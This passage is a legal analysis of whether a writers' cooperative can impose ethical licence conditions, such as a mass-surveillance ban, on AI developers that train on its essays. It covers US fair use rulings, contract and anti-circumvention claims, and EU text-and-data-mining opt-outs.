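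The trial judge in *Ross*, Stephanos Bibas, took the opposite view of fees in February 2025. He held that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough", whether or not Thomson Reuters had itself used the data to train AI. He also put the burden of proof on Ross. According to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025), he found that Ross had not produced enough evidence that no market for licensing the data could exist. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), the law professor Sag thought Bibas was wrong to rank market harm above the other factors, but conceded that his finding on market harm might be reasonable, since Ross set out to replace Westlaw.

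The parties argued about fees again on appeal. According to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, Thomson Reuters noted that Ross had paid a third party after being refused a licence. Ross replied that there was no market because nobody else had used headnotes for AI. Brinsa says the Third Circuit found market harm because Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw. On that reading, the ruling gives little support to an author whose only loss is a licence fee.

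The California judges disagreed about market dilution, the argument about competing output. Alsup thought it no different from complaining that teaching children to write produces competing works. Chhabria answered that a model lets one person produce enormous numbers of competing works, with the potential "to flood the market". He expected that developers would generally need to pay for training material. But the thirteen authors suing Meta had barely raised the point and offered no useful evidence, so Meta won. Chhabria's remarks on dilution weren't needed for that result and don't bind other judges.

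Dilution is probably the cooperative's best argument against fair use, but the cooperative would need evidence of it. It could compare its traffic, memberships and commissions before and after chatbots began answering the questions its essays address, and separate the chatbots' effect from other causes. It gives the essays away, so it has no sales figures that could show a loss, though its members may earn money from books or talks that the essays promote.

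### The Justice Department and the New York cases

The next large test is the OpenAI litigation in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is hearing claims by the New York Times, other newspapers and book authors together. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, published early in 2026, the fair use question was due to reach summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, in August.

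On 1 September, the U.S. Department of Justice sided with OpenAI in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026). It argues that training is an "extraordinarily transformative" use that reveals nothing to the public, and that if a chatbot later reproduces an article, a court can judge that output separately. It would count as market harm only competition from text that substantially resembles the protected parts of the original, and it calls Chhabria's dilution theory "deeply flawed". The department argues that, by Chhabria's logic, Joan Didion, who typed out Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how the sentences worked, should have been liable to him every time she published.

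The department also warns, on policy grounds, that licence fees could leave training to the few companies able to pay them, would mostly benefit established media, and would help foreign competitors that do not respect American copyright. *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a New York Times spokesman as replying that the administration was siding with a handful of trillion-dollar companies that simply need to pay fairly.

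The brief has advisory rather than legal weight, as Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026) notes. It also conflicts with the U.S. Copyright Office, which took dilution seriously in its 2025 report. The department argues that the Office's view deserves no deference.

The department is right that copyright doesn't protect a genre or a style, but its strict separation of training from product is harder to reconcile with *Ross*. Ross's product showed users only public court opinions, which copied nothing from the headnotes, so under the department's test it caused no relevant market harm. Ross pointed the Third Circuit to the brief, and Thomson Reuters replied that the brief did not support Ross's defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. The court ruled for Thomson Reuters the same month. Its decision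 does not bind judges in New York or California, and Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, still described the question as unsettled on 5 November. For now, a developer that trains a general chatbot on lawfully obtained essays has the stronger argument, though a well-prepared plaintiff could change that.

### If the developer does need the licence

Even if the cooperative proves market harm and defeats fair use, it must still show that the developer copied without permission, which depends on whether the cooperative's licence terms are conditions.

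*Jacobsen v. Katzer* is the more encouraging precedent. Robert Jacobsen managed an open-source software project for controlling model trains. Its licence let anyone modify and distribute the files provided that, among other things, they kept the authors' names and copyright notices and explained their changes. Matthew Katzer's company put some of the files into a commercial product without doing any of this. The trial judge thought Jacobsen had at most a contract claim. The Federal Circuit disagreed and held that the terms were conditions, partly because of the words "provided that" and partly because they protected Jacobsen's control over how others modified and distributed his work. The court also held that an author may ask for compliance instead of money.

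*MDY v. Blizzard* is a difficulty for the cooperative. MDY sold Glider, a program that automatically played the early levels of the online game World of Warcraft. Blizzard, the game's publisher, banned such programs in its terms. Running the game copies it into a computer's memory, so Blizzard argued that players who used Glider lost their licence and infringed its copyright. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument, holding that a breach is infringement only if the copying exceeds the licence and the owner's complaint concerns an exclusive right, such as reproduction or distribution. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, a software company could turn any behaviour it disliked into infringement by forbidding it as a condition of the licence.

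The surveillance ban in clause 3 is that kind of term, and the cooperative's case is weaker than Blizzard's. Blizzard lost even though its players broke the rule while the game was being copied into memory, whereas a developer may break the ban long after copying the essays. Under *MDY*, the ban is almost certainly a covenant. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google are all headquartered in California, where federal trial courts must follow the Ninth Circuit. *Jacobsen* cannot override *MDY* because it came from a court that mainly hears patent appeals and was applying Ninth Circuit law.

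The duty in clause 2 to publish values before copying has a better chance, because the cooperative would be complaining about unlicensed copying. The developer would reply that publishing a document about its values has no more to do with copyright than playing a game by hand does. It could add that Jacobsen's terms concerned the copied files, whereas clause 2 concerns the company.

One answer for the cooperative is a footnote in *MDY*, where the judges accepted that someone who keeps using a work without paying for it may infringe, although payment isn't an exclusive right either. The cooperative could argue that publication is a form of payment, citing *Jacobsen* for the point that payment need not be in money. But the Ninth Circuit treated payment as a special case, and it isn't clear that a judge would extend the exception to publication. The second half of clause 2, which requires the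 developer to keep the document up to date, has the same weakness as the surveillance ban, because it concerns conduct after the copying.

### A breach years after training

Suppose a developer publishes its values in 2027, copies the essays, trains a model, and sells the model for mass surveillance in 2031. The copying was lawful in 2027, so the sale would matter under copyright only if it made that copying unlawful retroactively.

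Courts have been reluctant to read licences that way. In *Graham v. James* (1998), a programmer had let a publisher put his program on a CD-ROM in return for royalties and credit, and had handed over the program before either was due. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, presumed that the publisher's duties were covenants rather than conditions, because a duty that falls due after the other side has begun to perform is not normally a condition. A serious breach may let the author cancel the licence, but only uses after the cancellation infringe.

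Cancelling the licence under clause 5 still has some value. The 2027 model would remain lawful, but copying the essays again to train the next model would infringe unless fair use excused it. Developers build new models often, so a developer could soon lose the use of the essays. That would rarely harm the developer, because the essays are such a small part of any corpus.

Supplying the old model might also infringe if its weights contain memorised essays. If the Copyright Office is right that memorised text exists in the weights, giving a customer the weights also gives them copies of those essays. This argument would cover only passages the cooperative could show the model had memorised, and it would be harder to apply to a customer who uses the model over the internet and never receives the weights.

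The cooperative would do better to test the developer's position at the moment of copying. It could replace the opening of clause 3 with this:

> When you copy this essay, you do not supply any model for mass surveillance, and you have not agreed or offered to do so.

Under the new wording, a company with a surveillance contract in 2027 would have no permission from the start. A company that signed one in 2031 would have to leave the essays out of its next model, even if the cooperative had not yet discovered the contract and cancelled the licence. The new wording gives up any copyright claim over the model already in use, but that claim was weak anyway. The *MDY* objection also remains, because a judge could still decide that a company's customers are unrelated to the right to copy an essay. But the judge would at least be deciding whether permission existed on the day of the copying.

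### A licence that asks for no money

The licence might also make fair use harder for a developer to establish. If developers could have licensed the cooperative's essays, copying them without accepting the licence's terms arguably harms a market for licences. A developer could object that the cooperative doesn't charge for the licence, so it loses no money.

The cooperative can reply that the statute refers to a work's "value" as well as its market, and that the court in *Jacobsen* recognised that authors can benefit economically from licences that charge nothing. It can also cite *Philpot v. Independent Journal Review* (2024), in which the Fourth Circuit rejected a fair use defence from a news site that had used a concert photograph without crediting the photographer, who had offered it free in return for credit. But the site had only displayed the photograph, which is much less transformative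 than training.

Federal courts in New York may be more willing than those in California to count lost licence fees. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the Second Circuit counted them against a company whose scientists photocopied journal articles, because a working system for selling such licences already existed. The court considered only markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed", partly to answer the objection that this reasoning is circular. Publishers now sell training licences to AI companies, which helps the newspapers show that such a market exists. The cooperative would have to show that developers also accept licences with ethical conditions, and one developer willing to take such a licence would be better evidence than the licence text.

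A free licence also weakens one of the Justice Department's policy arguments, that fees would shut small developers out of training. But developers would still bear the cost of finding and obeying each site's terms.

However, Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count fees that developers would have paid, so they would be unlikely to count a condition that brings in no money. The cooperative's main complaint is also about what happens to people under surveillance, while the fourth factor concerns the market for the essays. A judge might even take the free offer as evidence that the essays have no market that training could harm.

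The licence alone therefore adds little to the market-harm argument. A paid alternative would add more, because it would give the essays a price and the court a loss to measure. The cooperative could let developers that won't publish their values pay a fee instead, and keep the surveillance ban in both versions. Its members would have to accept that developers could pay to avoid one of the two conditions they asked for.

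## Binding a developer by contract or access rules in the United States

If training on the essays is fair use, a developer doesn't need the cooperative's licence, but it may still be bound by a contract or have broken a law on how it obtained the text. Fair use is a defence to copyright infringement, not to breach of contract. A developer that supplied its model for mass surveillance could therefore be liable for breach even if its copying was lawful, but only if it had agreed not to supply the model for that use.

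### When posted terms become a contract

Lawyers divide website terms into two types. Click-wrap terms require the visitor to click a button or tick a box, and courts generally enforce them. Browse-wrap terms, such as the cooperative's notice, sit on the site, often behind a link at the foot of the page, and are meant to bind anyone who uses the site.

Under *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network*, a 2022 Ninth Circuit ruling, browse-wrap terms can bind a visitor who actually knows about them. They bind anyone else only if the site displayed them conspicuously and the visitor did something, such as clicking a button, that clearly showed agreement. One AI company failed this test with its own users in August 2026, when a California federal judge found that the sign-up and chat screens of its chatbot, Grok, did not give reasonably conspicuous notice of the company's terms, according to Law360's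 *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. A crawler doesn't click anything, and possibly nobody at the developer has ever looked at the essays, so the cooperative would have to prove that the developer actually knew about the terms.

The cooperative can make a developer aware of its terms by sending a letter. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data*, the social media company X sued a business that collects and sells web data. Bright Data had accepted X's terms when it opened an account, but argued that it had since closed the account and now scraped only pages that anyone could see. In May 2024 the Northern District of California rejected that argument and held that a sophisticated company that knew the terms and kept scraping had impliedly agreed to them. The cooperative could therefore send its terms to every developer whose crawler appears in its server logs. If the crawler came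 back, the cooperative could argue that the developer had accepted them.

The terms would also have to cover visitors without accounts. Rub recounts in *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For* that Meta lost a similar case in January 2024 because the court decided that scraping Facebook and Instagram without logging in was not "use" of them under Meta's terms. A contract claim in California also requires damage. X's claim about unauthorised access failed at first because X had not identified any harm from the access. The cooperative would struggle to say what it lost when a developer sold a model to a surveillance agency.

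The letter has no effect on a developer that takes the essays from somebody else's dataset, because that developer never visits the site and so does nothing there that could count as agreement. If it used Common Crawl, it promised to respect each site's terms, but it made that promise to Common Crawl, not to the cooperative. The cooperative would have to persuade a judge that the promise was meant to let individual sites sue, and a general clause about millions of unnamed sites is weak evidence of that.

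Reddit has faced the same problem. Reddit (2025), its complaint against the scraping company SerpApi, the AI search company Perplexity and others, alleges that three scraping companies collected its posts from Google's search results and gained access to almost three billion results pages in two weeks. Reddit's later claims against SerpApi and Perplexity did not include breach of its user agreement.

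### Pre-emption

A claim under a valid contract can still fail because federal copyright law displaces, or pre-empts, some state-law claims. Section 301 of the Copyright Act pre-empts a state-law claim if it concerns the kind of work copyright covers and asserts a right equivalent to one of copyright's exclusive rights. The essays plainly meet the first part of the test. For the second, courts ask whether the claim has an "extra element" that makes it qualitatively different from an infringement claim.

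Courts disagree on whether a promise is itself the extra element (Skadden, *District Court Adopts Broad View of Copyright Preemption in Data Scraping Case*, 2024). The leading case for the view that it is one is the Seventh Circuit's 1996 decision in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*. ProCD sold a telephone-directory database on CD-ROM with a licence that barred commercial use of the consumer edition. Matthew Zeidenberg bought that edition and resold the listings online. The court enforced the licence, reasoning that a contract, unlike a copyright, binds only the parties to it. Under that reasoning, almost any contract claim survives preemption.

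The Second Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius publishes song lyrics whose copyright belongs to others, and its terms forbid commercial copying. Genius hid a pattern of straight and curly apostrophes in its transcriptions, and the pattern appeared in Google's search results. The court held that copyright law pre-empted the contract claim because the claim was in substance a complaint about copying. Rub notes that Ninth Circuit decisions tend towards the *ProCD* view.

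The cooperative's surveillance ban would have a good chance even under *Genius*, because the cooperative would be complaining that a developer supplied a model to a surveillance agency, which copyright gives no author a right to prevent. For the same reason, the ban was a poor licence condition under *MDY v. Blizzard*. The duty to publish values before copying works better as a condition, but a contract claim that the developer copied without publishing first sounds like a claim of unauthorised copying. The cooperative could put the duty in its terms twice, as a condition of the licence and as a separate promise to publish within 30 days of training on an essay.

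#### The broader test in Bright Data

Alsup relied on conflict pre-emption rather than the extra-element test, considering whether X's terms undermined the purposes of copyright law. In May 2024 he dismissed X's claims about scraping and selling data, and that November he refused to revive them. His November order in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (Alsup, 2024) restated three conflicts. X's terms interfered with users' right to decide who could copy their posts, which belonged to the users and not to X. The terms also prevented fair use by other people, and they restricted the use of facts and figures that copyright leaves free to everyone.

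The cooperative largely avoids two of these. Its members own the essays and have authorised it to set terms, and it doesn't restrict anyone who takes facts from an essay without copying the text. The conflict with fair use remains, and Rub considers it central to the decision and thinks it could threaten almost all terms against scraping. The cooperative can reply that its terms allow training and restrict only what the developer does with the result. A judge might answer that the law permits fair use without requiring anything in return, even a promise.

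Alsup also considered the purpose of X's terms. X argued that it protected users' privacy and avoided selling data to bad people, whereas Bright Data would sell to anyone. Alsup replied that X was not suing over any of those harms and was "happy to allow" copying "so long as it gets paid". The cooperative charges nothing and would be suing over surveillance itself, so it has a stronger argument than X that it is protecting something other than the value of its text. Rub's reading supports this, because he would treat contracts that protect values such as privacy differently from those that only control information.

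This complicates offering a paid alternative, which might help the cooperative against a fair use defense. If developers can pay instead of publishing their values, the duty to publish starts to look like X's terms, because the owner will give up the principle for money. This would not affect the surveillance ban.

Standard terms are more vulnerable than negotiated ones. In a passage quoted by the blog *Property, intangible*, Alsup objected to a "massive regime of adhesive terms", meaning terms that the other side can only take or leave. Terms on 12,000 essays are hardly a massive regime. But developers are more likely to heed a clause that thousands of sites share, and such a clause would begin to resemble what Alsup objected to.

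#### Reddit v. Anthropic

In March 2026, another judge of the same court, Trina Thompson, was much more receptive to contract claims. Reddit had sued Anthropic in a California state court for scraping its forums to train Claude, with five claims that included breach of contract and trespass. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was really about copyright, but Thompson sent it back. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, reports that she found an extra element beyond copyright in every claim, including restrictions on "the method and purpose of access". Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) reports that she also counted Reddit's promises to protect its users' privacy, which Anthropic had allegedly disrupted by bypassing technical safeguards.

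The word "purpose" is encouraging for the cooperative, because its surveillance ban restricts purpose, but the order is weaker authority than its language suggests. Thompson wrote that Reddit's user agreement bound Anthropic, but she was relying on Reddit's allegations, and Anthropic's lawyer called the contract "an allegation of a bargain". She was deciding only which court should hear the case, and federal judges must resolve any doubt about that in favour of the state court. She left the California court to decide whether Anthropic agreed to anything.

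### Open-source licences in Doe v. GitHub

In *Doe v. GitHub*, anonymous programmers are trying to enforce the licence terms on published code that was used to train an AI system. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, hosts code that programmers publish under open-source licences. Most of these licences require anyone who copies the code to keep the author's name and the licence text with it. GitHub and OpenAI trained the coding assistant Copilot on public repositories, and the programmers sued both companies and Microsoft because Copilot sometimes reproduced code without the author's name or the licence text.

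Judge Jon Tigar dismissed most of the claims in May 2023, including those for unjust enrichment, unfair competition and breach of GitHub's own terms, according to Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub*. He let the programmers pursue a claim for breach of the open-source licences. After two rounds of dismissals and amendments, two contract claims remained, along with one under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids removing copyright information from a work.

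Tigar then dismissed the DMCA claim, and on 16 September 2026 the Ninth Circuit agreed. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.*, Miller (2026) reasoned for the court that Copilot writes new code that never had the information, rather than removing it from an existing copy. On appeal the programmers also argued that the companies had removed the information while preparing the training data, but the judges refused to consider this because the programmers had not properly raised it before.

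The cooperative would need that second argument, because data cleaning removes its notice, and the DMCA counts a work's terms of use as copyright management information. Judge Stein in New York allowed a claim of this kind to proceed in December 2025, although Judge Chhabria had rejected one in *Kadrey*.

The contract claims were not part of the appeal, so they remain in the case, which began almost four years ago. No court has yet decided whether Copilot's makers agreed to the licences or broke them. A win for the programmers would help the cooperative show that terms attached to published work can bind a company that trains on it. It would help less with the surveillance ban, because the programmers object to how Copilot reproduces their code, not to who uses it. GitHub also hosts the code and the licences on its own site, so it would struggle to claim that it didn't know about them.

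### Signs and locks

The DMCA separately forbids getting around a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. This could help the cooperative because it applies even if the developer hasn't agreed to anything. The developer may be liable even if its copying is fair use. In *MDY*, the Ninth Circuit also held that bypassing an access control can violate the DMCA without any copyright infringement, although it left open whether fair use might be a defence.

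Judge Stein ruled in *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI* on 15 December 2025 that a robots.txt file is not an access control under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Ziff Davis, which publishes Mashable and CNET, alleged that OpenAI's crawler had ignored robots.txt files telling it to stay away. In a passage reproduced on Barry Sookman's blog, Stein compared the files to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass". The statute requires a measure that makes a visitor supply information or go through some process to get in. A crawler can fetch the page without doing either, so ignoring the file is not circumvention.

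Ziff Davis then proposed a more detailed complaint. It alleged that reputable operators program their crawlers to obey robots.txt by default, and that OpenAI had reprogrammed its crawler after employees found that compliance hindered their work. Stein rejected the new complaint three days after the first ruling. He reasoned that even if this were true, the file has no effect unless the crawler's operator has chosen to obey it. *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the decision covers only this part of the DMCA. Robots.txt could still matter in other claims, for instance as evidence that a developer knew it was unwelcome.

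A bot check has fared better in court. Google uses a system called SearchGuard to test whether a visitor is human before it shows search results. On 31 July 2026, a federal court in New York let Reddit proceed with most of its DMCA claims against SerpApi and Perplexity for allegedly evading SearchGuard. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the defendants argued that nothing controls access to pages that people can freely read. The judge compared SearchGuard to a door that uses facial recognition to admit only residents. The judge also held that Reddit's claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition were pre-empted, even though Reddit alleged that the defendants had evaded a barrier.

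Google's own suit against SerpApi went worse. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* reports that a California judge required the copyright owner to have set up or authorised the barrier, which Google had not shown. The cooperative could easily meet that requirement by getting its members' written authority for a bot check. Unlike robots.txt, the check could then block crawlers whose developers had not accepted the cooperative's terms.

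### Computer misuse and trespass

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, forbids access to a computer "without authorization". In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, hiQ had scraped public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might leave their jobs, and LinkedIn told it to stop. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit held, in a preliminary ruling, that the Act probably doesn't apply to pages open to everyone. It also warned that letting platforms decide who may collect data they don't own could create "information monopolies". The cooperative's members do own their essays, but the essays are open to everyone, so a claim under the Act against a developer that ignored the cooperative's terms would probably fail. As Rub notes, LinkedIn eventually won the case by enforcing its user agreement.

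A login would help, because a developer that used false credentials would get past a real barrier. It would still matter who gained access. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted an order against Perplexity, whose AI agent had visited Amazon on behalf of users. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judges treated the user as the one who had gained access, and left contract and trespass claims open. The ruling is unlikely to protect a developer that runs its own crawler to collect training data. The cooperative would also need to show a loss of at least $5,000. ZwillGen notes that the judges did not have to apply this requirement.

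California's law of trespass to chattels, which covers interference with someone's property, requires real impairment. X's first complaint failed because it alleged only that Bright Data had sent requests in breach of the terms. Its second complaint, which alleged intermittent server failures and more than $100 million a year in extra server capacity, survived. A crawler that fetched one essay a second would copy all 12,000 in three hours and twenty minutes, with little effect on the cooperative's server. Trespass could matter only if crawlers came back so often that the site slowed down or the cooperative had to pay for more capacity.

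### Choosing how to publish

The cooperative can post its terms, require readers to log in, or negotiate a data-access agreement with each developer that wants the essays.

| Method | Whom it binds | What it costs in reach |
|---|---|---|
| Posting terms | Developers that crawl the site themselves and know the terms | Almost nothing |
| Requiring a login | Account holders who accept the terms | Search traffic and casual readers |
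| Signing a data-access agreement | Each company that signs | No public readers, but few developers will sign |

Requiring readers to log in and tick a box accepting the terms solves most of the problem of proving agreement, and it supports a DMCA claim against anyone who bypasses the login. It would also defeat much of the cooperative's purpose, since its members publish essays for people to read. Search engines could no longer index the full text, and some readers who followed a link would leave at the sign-up page. Older copies would remain in Common Crawl's archives, so a login would mainly protect new essays.

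A signed agreement is the strongest of the three, but it requires a developer that is willing to sign. Nobody can dispute that the developer agreed, and Rub thinks negotiated terms are much more likely to survive pre-emption than standard ones. The agreement can also require the developer to bind its customers to the surveillance ban.

The cooperative should probably keep the essays open, post its terms and send them to known developers, and use a bot check if its readers will tolerate one. It could offer signed agreements for material that isn't on the site, such as new essays before publication or drafts with editors' comments. A developer that only wants the existing essays has little reason to sign, because it can get most of them from an old crawl without agreeing to anything.

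## Reserving rights against AI training in the European Union

An author in the United States cannot opt out of fair use. European Union law also lets developers copy text for automated analysis without asking, but a rightholder can withdraw that permission in advance, and a developer that copies anyway infringes copyright. Whether this opt-out applies depends on where the copying takes place. The cooperative's members don't have to be European to use it, because copyright treaties generally require countries to protect foreign authors as they protect their own.

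### Two exceptions for mining

The rules come from the 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market, which each member state has written into its own law. The directive defines text and data mining (TDM) as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns and correlations.

Article 3 covers research organisations, such as universities, and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries and museums. They may copy works to which they have lawful access in order to mine them for scientific research. Authors cannot opt out, and Article 7 makes any contract term to the contrary unenforceable.

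Article 4 covers everyone, including companies that train commercial models. They may copy any work they can lawfully access, and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires, unless the rightholder has "expressly reserved" this use. The rightholder must do so "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" if the work is openly available online. This opt-out is called a rights reservation. Article 7 doesn't protect the Article 4 exception, so a website's terms can also exclude it, as Lawenda (2026) notes in *Who sets the consent signal?*

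Courts in the EU had consistently treated AI training as text and data mining by the end of 2025, according to Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025), so the cooperative should assume that Article 4 applies. The directive is older than ChatGPT, however, and some scholars doubt that training a generative model counts as mining. If it doesn't, developers need permission for every text they copy in Europe, and authors don't need to opt out.

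### Reserve everything, then license

If the cooperative reserves nothing, a developer that copies the essays in France can rely on Article 4, which requires nothing in return, and ignore the cooperative's terms, as it could under fair use. If the cooperative validly reserves its rights, the developer loses the exception and needs permission, which the cooperative can give through a licence that includes its ethical conditions. Reserving rights is the only way to use copyright to impose an ethical condition on commercial training in the EU, because under Article 4 an author can only leave the general permission in place or withdraw it.

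The sentence that the cooperative first printed under its essays does not withdraw anything. It begins "You may use this essay to train an AI model", and a developer could treat it as an offer of permission that it doesn't need. The short notice should read more like this:

> We reserve all rights to text and data mining of this essay under Article 4(3) of Directive (EU) 2019/790. You may mine it only under our licence.

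According to LG München I's *Endurteil v. 11.11.2025* (2025), a judgment of the Munich regional court, GEMA, the society that licenses music rights in Germany, changed its membership agreement in May 2022 so that members authorized it to declare reservations for them. Since 2023, its terms for online music have also required licensees to declare a reservation. The cooperative should get the same authority from its members and require anyone who reposts an essay to repeat the reservation, because a developer that finds the essay on another site will otherwise say that it saw none.

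Rightholders do license these rights. In December 2025, the Danish Ministry of Culture approved a collective licence for text and data mining and the use of works in AI tools, as Foged (2026) reports in *First extended collective licence approval for text and data mining*.

Reserving all mining would also affect search engines and plagiarism checkers, which analyse text automatically, so the licence should let them continue without conditions. The cooperative could instead reserve only AI training, as many sites do. Lawenda found that 93% of the opt-outs on Czech websites applied only to training.

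However, the cooperative cannot reserve its rights only against unethical developers. A reservation can be limited to one kind of mining, such as training, but Article 4 makes no provision for limiting it by what developers do with a model, perhaps years later, as the surveillance ban would. A crawler could not determine whether such a notice applied to it, and a judge might well decide that the cooperative had not expressly reserved any rights. The cooperative therefore has to reserve its rights against every commercial developer and put the ethical terms in the licence.

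### Research that a reservation cannot stop

The leading case on both exceptions is *Kneschke v. LAION*. LAION, a German non-profit, published a free dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs for training AI. To build it, LAION took a list of image addresses and captions, downloaded each image in the second half of 2021 and used software to check that it matched its caption. LAION published the addresses and captions, but not the images. One of the downloaded images was a preview of a photograph by Robert Kneschke on a stock agency's website, whose terms prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". Kneschke sued LAION in Hamburg and lost, both at first instance and on appeal.

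Both courts held that the research exception covered the download. According to CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), a translation of a court press release, the appeal judges reasoned that building the dataset was a methodical process aimed at future knowledge. They held that it didn't matter that commercial developers could use the dataset, because anyone can use what an open-source project publishes.

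A non-profit could therefore copy the cooperative's essays for a research corpus even if the cooperative had reserved its rights. However, Article 3 does not permit the non-profit to publish those copies. LAION published only links, so a company that uses one to download a work makes its own copy and needs its own exception. For a commercial company, that exception is Article 4, under which the reservation applies.

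Trained models leave a bigger gap, because if a university trains a model on the essays for research and releases the weights, a company that adapts the model may never copy an essay. The directive denies research status to a body if a company controls it and gets preferential access to its results. This rule addresses the most obvious abuse but doesn't affect an independent university that releases its model to everyone.

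### When a reservation is machine-readable

Most of the litigation has been about what form a reservation must take. In September 2024, the Hamburg Regional Court said, in a remark not needed for the result, that a reservation in ordinary language could be enough if a machine could interpret it. In December 2025, the Higher Regional Court disagreed and held that the stock agency's terms were not a valid reservation. According to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, the judges required that software be able to interpret the words, not just detect them, because German legislators wanted mining to run automatically. They found that Kneschke had not shown that software could interpret the terms in the second half of 2021.

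Given that date, the cooperative can argue that the same test might lead to a different result for a crawl in 2026, because today's language models can easily read the notice above and report that it prohibits unlicensed mining. Lawenda notes that the judges also described the requirement as open to any technology.

A Danish court has since taken a stricter view. BoligPortal, a housing website, had put its opt-out in its data and privacy policy and won a preliminary injunction against ReData for scraping its listings. The Eastern High Court lifted the injunction on 12 May 2026. According to Hogan Lovells' *BoligPortal A/S v. ReData A/S (Danish Eastern High Court)*, the judges held that a reservation counts only if the automated processes typically used in scraping recognise it and therefore refrain from using the content. A further appeal is pending.

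Under the Danish test, a good language model's ability to understand the cooperative's notice doesn't matter if ordinary scrapers don't use such models. This gives developers some control over the standard, because prose won't count as long as they build crawlers that ignore it. The practical argument for the test is that a crawler may visit billions of pages, and running a language model on each would take far more computing power than reading a short file. The cooperative can easily add a line to robots.txt because it runs its own site, but an author who publishes on somebody else's platform may not be able to.

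The Amsterdam District Court had also required a machine-readable reservation in *DPG Media v. HowardsHome*, on 30 October 2024. Mondaq's *AI and the redefinition of law in code* describes the dispute, in which news publishers objected to an aggregation service that automatically reused their feeds. The publishers' robots.txt file excluded only certain AI crawlers, which the court found insufficient. Authors who block only the developers they distrust may therefore fail to reserve their rights against any others.

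In December 2024, the Budapest Court of Appeal accepted a robots.txt file as a machine-readable objection in a case about a search engine. A clear robots.txt instruction that covers all AI training is therefore much safer than an objection written in prose, although no ruling yet settles the question for the whole EU.

National laws also differ, as Lawenda's comparison of five shows. German, Czech and Hungarian law require machine-readable form for works online, and Hungarian law also requires the rightholder to object in advance. Polish law requires metadata as well. Slovak law doesn't specify a form, though judges must interpret it in line with the directive. The cooperative can't know which country a developer will copy the essays in, so it should meet the strictest requirements.

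A reservation of rights written in prose may still be effective for essays behind a login. The directive mentions machine-readable means only for content that is publicly available online, and its recital 18 suggests using contracts or declarations in other cases. A developer that accepted the cooperative's terms when it created an account would have little basis for arguing that its crawler could not read them.

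#### The case before the Federal Court of Justice

Kneschke appealed to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which heard the case on 3 September 2026. His lawyer argued that comparing one image with one caption wasn't data mining, because mining means analysing large amounts of data. LAION's lawyer called it a model example of data mining, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*. The presiding judge confirmed that the download was a reproduction, leaving open whether an exception justified it.

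He also explained that the German court must refer open questions about the directive to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Six days later, Preiss (2026), in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform*, described the court as poised to refer questions about mining, machine-readable opt-outs and research. Its decision is due on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). If it refers the case, a final answer on what form an opt-out must take could take years.

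#### Who makes the reservation

In October 2026, Lawenda also checked 3.4 million websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany, and found opt-outs from AI training on 45,837 of them, or about 1.3%. In every country, more than 93% of these opt-outs relied mainly on robots.txt. Fewer than one site in a thousand had an opt-out in its terms of service.

Many of the site owners had probably not chosen to opt out. One template from Shoptet, an e-commerce platform, produced 78% of the Czech opt-outs. Shoptet had added a line refusing AI training to its customers' robots.txt files in August or September, and the line stays there unless the shop owner changes the setting.

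Whether such a default counts as a reservation by the rightholder is an open question. In *Kneschke*, the appeal judges were willing to treat the stock agency's reservation as the photographer's, but the agency held a licence from him, which a web host usually doesn't have. A default that the author didn't choose would also be poor evidence that the author wanted to license the work on other terms. The cooperative should therefore set its own signal and keep dated copies of it.

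### What the AI Act adds

Reservations matter under the EU's AI Act as well as under copyright law. Article 53(1)(c) of the Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The policy must cover how they identify and respect reservations under Article 4(3) of the Copyright Directive, including with "state-of-the-art technologies". This phrase gives some support to the view that developers should use language models to read reservations written in prose.

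A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way for developers to meet this duty. Signatories commit to obeying robots.txt, any later version published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, and other appropriate machine-readable protocols. Lawenda points out that following the Code doesn't amount to complying with copyright law, and that reservations made by other appropriate means remain effective. A developer could therefore follow the Code and still infringe copyright by ignoring a valid reservation that its crawler wasn't built to read.

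The European Commission plans to publish a list of opt-out protocols that developers must respect, and began consulting on it in December 2025. According to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* (2025), a protocol must be state of the art, technically workable and widely adopted by rightholders across creative sectors. The Commission will review the list at least every two years. According to Lawenda, it had not published the list by October 2026.

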